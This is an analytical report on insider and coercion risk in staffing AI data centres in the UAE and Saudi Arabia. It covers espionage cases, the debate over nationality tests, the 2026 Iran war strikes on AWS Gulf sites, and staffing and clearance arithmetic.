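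Saudi Arabia had to recruit secretly inside someone else's company, while the UAE could openly hire people who had left US service. Twitter could have limited both employees' misuse by restricting its lookup tool. An employer has much less control over staff who have left. It can close their accounts and change passwords and procedures, but they still remember what they learned on the job. For example, an administrator who resigns from OpenAI in Abu Dhabi could take a job with an Emirati company and bring knowledge of how the operator approves access and where its cameras point.

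In 2022, Congress tightened the rules for people leaving designated intelligence posts, who must wait 30 months before doing security or intelligence work for a foreign government or a company it controls, unless they get a waiver. They must also report such work for five years. A later amendment made the ban permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

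If Humain hired a recently retired intelligence officer to run security at a Saudi campus, the law might apply, depending on the officer's old post and new duties. It does not cover an engineer who has only worked for AI companies.

### What statistics on American spies can show

Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the US Defense Department, examined 173 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Of the 37 who began after 1990, 24 were citizens by birth and 13 were naturalised. More than half of the 37 had relatives or close friends abroad, and Herbig found that foreign ties had become more common among offenders. A 2017 sequel extended the count to 209 people.

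A supporter of nationality tests could point out that naturalised citizens made up 35 percent of the recent spies, and an opponent could reply that most were born Americans. Neither figure shows which group is riskier without a base rate, meaning the number of people in each group who had access to secrets. If naturalised citizens held a share *s* of the jobs with access, their rate of spying relative to that of born citizens was:

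*r* = (13 / *s*) ÷ (24 / (1 − *s*))

They were about 4.9 times as likely to spy if they held 10 percent of those jobs, but the two rates were practically equal if they held 35 percent. There appears to be no public figure for that share over the period.

The whole US population is a poor substitute. A 2021 Cato Institute study by Alex Nowrasteh counted 1,485 spies in the United States from 1990 to 2019, including people who stole commercial secrets. Of these, 890 were foreign-born and 583 were US-born. Because far fewer residents are foreign-born, they were more likely to be identified as spies. But most residents never handle a secret that a foreign state wants, and foreign-born scientists and engineers may be more likely to have jobs that involve one.

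Even with the right base rate, the figures would cover only the spies investigators found, and investigators may look harder at people with foreign relatives. A higher rate could also reflect which employees foreign agencies choose to approach. Herbig studied only Americans, so the figures cannot be used to compare the risk posed by an Emirati technician with that posed by an Indian or American one.

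### The argument over nationality tests

The best argument for a nationality test is that a government has unusual power over its own citizens. A Saudi engineer may be loyal to an employer and still give in if state security threatens the engineer's parents. In March 2020 Saudi authorities detained two adult children of Saad Aljabri, a former intelligence official living in Canada, and the family says the aim was to force him to return. An engineer in Riyadh has even less protection and no second government to ask for help.

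An operator might reasonably worry more about a citizen of the host state than about someone whose family the host state cannot reach, without assuming that Saudis or Emiratis are dishonest.

The Twitter case gives this argument only limited support. The FBI found a note in which Alzabarah wrote that his "Father's matter" was trivial and that he had expected help with it, since one phone call could solve it. The complaint does not explain the matter. The note suggests that he wanted a favour for his father, and it does not mention a threat. He also wrote that he wanted a permanent job to secure his family's future. States can recruit people by offering to help their families as well as by threatening them, and the published evidence fits an offer of help better.

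Abouammo, the American, cited "mounting pressure" from his Saudi contacts as one of his reasons for leaving Twitter. He also received the largest known payments. He would have met a citizenship requirement, as the embassy guard Clayton Lonetree did.

Opponents of nationality tests argue that such cases show how the tests can create false assurance. A company that has limited a post to Americans may see less need to restrict the employee's access or check the logs. It can use other controls alongside a nationality test, but these cost money every year, and managers looking for savings may decide that a trusted group does not need them.

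A nationality test is also unfair to loyal employees because it excludes them for what their government might do. They can't remove the suspicion by working well or passing another interview. Some may resent that, and an employee with no prospect of promotion is easier for a recruiter to approach.

The smaller pool of candidates matters most when hiring administrators, since few people can run a large AI cluster. An operator that hires a less skilled American instead of a skilled Emirati may reduce the risk of coercion, but the American could miss a harmful command, as Microsoft's escorts could.

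It is more useful to ask who could put pressure on a particular employee, and how. An operator can check where the employee's close relatives live, who controls their right of residence, and whether they have large debts. It could then keep someone with many such ties off the team that approves access to encryption keys, but still employ them elsewhere. This screening would probably have raised concerns about Alzabarah. It might well have missed Abouammo, who seems to have acted mainly for money, so the operator would still need to limit what each person can do alone.

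### Pressure on Americans and third-country nationals

The host state still has power over a post when a foreigner replaces a citizen in it. Most foreign workers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia need a residence permit that depends on a job, and their families' permits often depend on theirs. A worker who loses the job has limited time to find another or leave. Long-term visas, such as the UAE's ten-year golden visa, free some skilled workers from depending on one employer, but the state can still cancel these visas.

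Stroud, an American, told Reuters that after she objected in 2017 to the targeting of Americans, her managers at Raven put her on leave and took her phones and passport. She said she could not return to the United States for two months.

The UAE arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, in May 2018 and accused him of spying. After his release, he said interrogators had pressed him to steal documents from the British Foreign Office. The UAE maintained that he was a spy and denied mistreating him. If his account is accurate, the authorities tried to recruit a foreigner by detaining him, without needing leverage over his family.

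Saudi Arabia also imprisoned Saad Almadi, a Florida retiree with US and Saudi citizenship, for 14 tweets he had posted in the United States. It arrested him during a family visit in November 2021, and a court sentenced him to 16 years, later increased to 19. After his release from prison, a travel ban kept him in the country, according to the Middle East Democracy Center's *Saudi authorities should quash new sentence against U.S. citizen Saad Almadi*. His case shows why an operator should ask about second citizenships. An engineer with both citizenships would pass a US-citizens-only test, but Saudi Arabia could treat the engineer as its own national.

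People with no tie to either country can face the same treatment. Saudi authorities held Fahd Ramadhan, a Dutch-Yemeni citizen, without charge for more than 18 months until June 2025, according to Amnesty International. He believed he was detained for sympathising online with a critic of the royal family. A government that can detain a foreigner over a few posts could also threaten foreign workers who maintain servers, though neither his case nor Almadi's involved an attempt to get an employer's data.

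An American usually has a powerful government that may intervene and a company that can find work elsewhere. A technician from Kerala may have neither. He may have borrowed money to get the job, and his family may live on what he sends home, so the threat of deportation alone could be enough to coerce him. If an operator bars Emiratis from a technician's post and hires him instead, the UAE could have as much power over him as over an Emirati.

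Foreign staff have a protection that most citizens of the host state lack, because they can return to a home abroad. An operator can make leaving easier for anyone who reports a threat by paying for the journey, continuing their salary and guaranteeing them a job outside the Gulf. These measures don't help someone the authorities have already stopped from leaving, so staff need a quick way to report the first approach to someone outside the host country.

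## Staffing Gulf data centres during the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Within three days, Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and the US government had ordered its non-emergency staff out of the UAE and Bahrain. An operator that reserved its on-site jobs for Americans would have had to keep them there against their government's advice, leave the jobs unfilled or waive its rule.

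### The strikes on Amazon and the threat to Stargate UAE

Drones hit two of Amazon's AWS data centres in the UAE, and another landed near a Bahrain site and damaged it, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Its status posts, copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), show that its main storage service in the UAE kept working normally after one of the three zones lost power, but began to fail when a second went down. On 2 March AWS expected the repairs to take at least a day.

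A month later, AWS had no date for recovery. An internal memo told staff to give both regions lower priority (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones "Hard Down" in Bahrain and Dubai*). Iran kept hitting the Bahrain sites. A strike on 1 April started a fire, and in July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres there after Iran said it had fired missiles at them, according to Al-Eqtisadiah.

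On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment and promised another update "in the coming months". Most customers had already moved to other regions. An AI company that kept the master copy of its model in the United States would lose computing capacity in such an attack, but not the model. It could also lose any user data stored only on the campus.

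In April Iran's armed forces released a video that warned Stargate UAE was a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. The Straits Times confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and came under attack during the war. The campus's technicians therefore work near a military target even if Iran never aims at the campus itself.

Construction continued. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the state-backed companies building the campus took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war, but it did not describe the measures.

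### Who left and who stayed

The US State Department's *United Arab Emirates Travel Advisory* (2026) records a 2 March order for non-emergency US government employees and the families of government workers to leave. Similar orders applied in five other countries, including Bahrain, according to AFP's *US State Dept orders non-emergency staff to leave six Mideast countries* (2026).

These orders did not bind private companies, whose American staff received only advice. A notice carried by OSAC (2026), the State Department's security-advice body for US organisations abroad, encouraged Americans to consider leaving the UAE if they could do so safely, and recommended that everyone else shelter indoors and go out only for essentials. An American technician who stayed and followed this advice could not have worked a shift at a data centre.

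The advice then changed every few weeks. Britain lifted its warning against travel to the UAE in June, after a deal between the United States and Iran (Tahir, 2026, in *UK lifts travel advisory for UAE*). In July the United States, Britain and Canada tightened their advice again (Dayanand, in *US, UK and Canada update travel warnings*).

By October the greater danger was in Saudi Arabia, where the Houthis, an Iran-aligned group in Yemen, were attacking airports and other infrastructure. The US government ordered its non-emergency staff and their families to leave from 23 October, and those who remained needed special permission to use Saudi airports, according to Al-Monitor's *US orders non-emergency staff to leave Saudi Arabia over security risks* (2026). The National's *US pulls diplomats from Saudi Arabia but denies wider Gulf withdrawal* (2026) reported that the US denied it was withdrawing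 more widely from the Gulf. Microsoft was due to open a cloud region in eastern Saudi Arabia in November.

Amazon temporarily closed its UAE facilities and offices and reportedly urged employees to work remotely (w.media's *Amazon, NVIDIA implement emergency measures in the Middle East*, 2026). To Vima reported that Google had to get about 1,000 people out of Dubai, at least some of them visitors. Firms in Dubai's financial district sent staff home amid reports that Iran was targeting technology companies, including Microsoft and Oracle (EnterpriseAM's *DIFC offices evacuate, while some revert to remote work protocols*).

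Most of these accounts concern office workers, who can work remotely. It is less clear what Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI did with the people who service their machines. G42 and OpenAI told Reuters in September that their work in the UAE was making progress, but did not mention staff.

Several large Indian IT companies told their employees to stay indoors and avoid unnecessary travel, according to Outlook Business' *TCS, Infosys, Others Scramble to Protect Staff in Gulf Countries* (2026). One of them, TCS, which has about 9,000 employees in West Asia and Africa, suspended all their travel to and from the region. An operator that relied on Indian technicians might therefore have kept more of its staff in the country than one that relied on Americans, but it could not have counted on those technicians to reach the site or on a relief shift to fly in.

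### Who entered the damaged buildings

Local firefighters responded to the first strike in the UAE. Mains power and the generators were off while they fought the fire, and AWS then had to wait for permission to restore power, according to TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes*. AWS's posts mention the safety of its "personnel" and "operators" and its work with local authorities, but not anyone's nationality or employer, or who inspected the damaged halls.

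No operator can insist on vetting a fire crew, and an escort may not be able to follow the crew into a burning hall. Cutting the power gives model weights some protection, because accelerator memory loses its contents within minutes at most and the drives are encrypted. The greater risk comes afterwards, when drives may be missing from the debris and every tamper alarm has gone off for reasons other than tampering. The operator would need to check each surviving drive against its inventory and inspect any server before loading weights on it again.

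### Three ways to continue without Americans on site

An operator can plan for an evacuation in at least three ways.

| Arrangement | What continues | Main weakness | What AWS's response shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators work from the United States | Control of accounts, software and keys | Nobody replaces failed hardware; the data link may fail | AWS repaired some services through software, but did not say where its engineers were |
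| A local deputy, approved in advance, takes over | Urgent work on site | The host state can put pressure on the deputy | AWS's posts do not describe one |
| The operator shuts the site down and withdraws the keys | Nothing at that site | Customers lose the service | One site lost power during the fire, but the posts mention no withdrawal of keys |

AWS's posts contain evidence only of remote administration, and that evidence is partial. AWS changed its software so that storage could run on the remaining equipment, and rerouted traffic away from the damaged sites. But it acknowledged that some services could not fully return until people had repaired the buildings.

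AWS relied more on telling customers to move their work to other regions. An AI company could similarly send users' requests to a campus elsewhere if it had enough spare chips. The head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that computing capacity was already scarce. Emirati agencies might also require their data to stay in the country.

A deputy is useful only if the operator has vetted them before the crisis. Otherwise, the operator has to give emergency access to whoever is left. The deputy could be authorised to admit firefighters, supervise a repair and shut down a hall, without having access to the encryption keys. A Saudi or Emirati deputy would be less likely to leave and would count towards the hiring quota, but would be more exposed to pressure from the host state.

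Withdrawing the keys does not remove the weights from servers that are already running. The operator could program each server to erase its weights unless it received fresh permission from the United States every few hours. But then a cut cable could stop the whole campus, and cables are more likely to fail in a war.

The three arrangements work best together. Administrators in the United States can run the systems, deputies can handle urgent physical work, and the operator can shut down any site where fewer than two approved people remain. A nationality rule would then apply mainly to jobs that an evacuation doesn't interrupt.

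An operator must also consider which workers are left in danger. If the Americans go home and a technician from Kerala stays because his residence permit depends on the job, the staffing plan relies on him having little choice. The operator could offer everyone the same right to leave with pay, but would then have to plan for more empty posts.

### How many people it takes to fill a post

A post filled at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people at 40 hours each. That leaves out absences. If each person works 44 weeks a year after leave, public holidays, sickness and training, the number needed is:

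*n* = (168 × 52) ÷ (40 × 44) ≈ 4.96

Staffing one post takes about five people. A rule that two people must always be present or approve each action raises this to ten, and three sites with the same rule need 30. With 48-hour weeks, the ordinary legal maximum in both countries, the three sites would need about 25 people.

The calculation matters for the reported plan to split the Abu Dhabi campus, originally designed as a single 10-square-mile site, among several sites across the country. The Straits Times reported that the first phase is expected to stay where it is, with extra protection against air attack. G42 said work was going as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision.

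The table is an illustration. Reuters did not report the number of sites, so the site counts of three and five are assumptions, as are the posts.

| Posts filled at all hours | One site | Three sites | Five sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two administrators in the United States, serving every site | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two technicians at each site | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Four guards at each site | 20 | 60 | 100 |
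| Total | 40 | 100 | 160 |

These are minimums. A large site would need many more than two technicians per shift, and splitting the same servers among three sites would not triple the repairs. But every site needs its minimum cover, however few servers it has.

Keeping two technicians at a site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week. In an evacuation, the remaining staff might work 12 hours every day for a few days, a rate of 84 hours a week, so four people could cover the site. A team of six Americans and four approved colleagues of other nationalities could therefore keep going briefly if all the Americans left. If the operator required an American in every pair, at least two Americans would have to stay at each site, or six across three sites, and they would be exhausted within a week or so.

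Other parts of the new plan would also affect staffing. Officials are considering building halls underground and keeping the most sensitive data, such as the military's, at mountain sites. An underground hall may have fewer entrances to guard, but people may take longer to escape a fire. Backup power and cooling systems need more maintenance workers. Interceptors and jamming equipment would probably bring Emirati military personnel close to the site, and the operator would have no say in choosing them.

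More sites also make it less likely that one strike will stop everything. But AWS's experience in the UAE suggests that three sites are not enough if a service can survive the loss of only one. To survive the loss of two, an operator would need spare capacity at the remaining sites and the staff to run it.

### Clearance delays and the supply of staff

Operators could not quickly refill posts that required a security clearance by getting new staff cleared. In late 2024, a new top-secret clearance typically took about eight months and a secret clearance four to five, though these times may have changed since. In 2026, the first departure order came two days after the war began.

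The delay would be a burden even in peacetime. If a classified contract required top-secret clearances for all 30 technicians in the three-site example, and each stayed for two years, the operator would have to replace 15 a year. At eight months per case, it would have about ten applications in progress at any time (15 × 8/12).

Hiring people who already have clearances would avoid the wait. The cleared guards at embassy building sites show that some cleared Americans will work abroad, but few guards have the technical skills to diagnose a failed accelerator. A Gulf campus would need people who had a clearance and data-centre skills and were willing to live in a country their government might tell them to leave. The number of such people is hard to estimate, and the war has probably made them more expensive to hire.

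A reserve team in Texas or Mumbai would be little help while airports were closed. The operator would have to keep spare approved technicians in the Gulf before a crisis began and pay them even when there was no crisis. Adding one person per post in the three-site example would mean six more technicians, a 20 percent increase.
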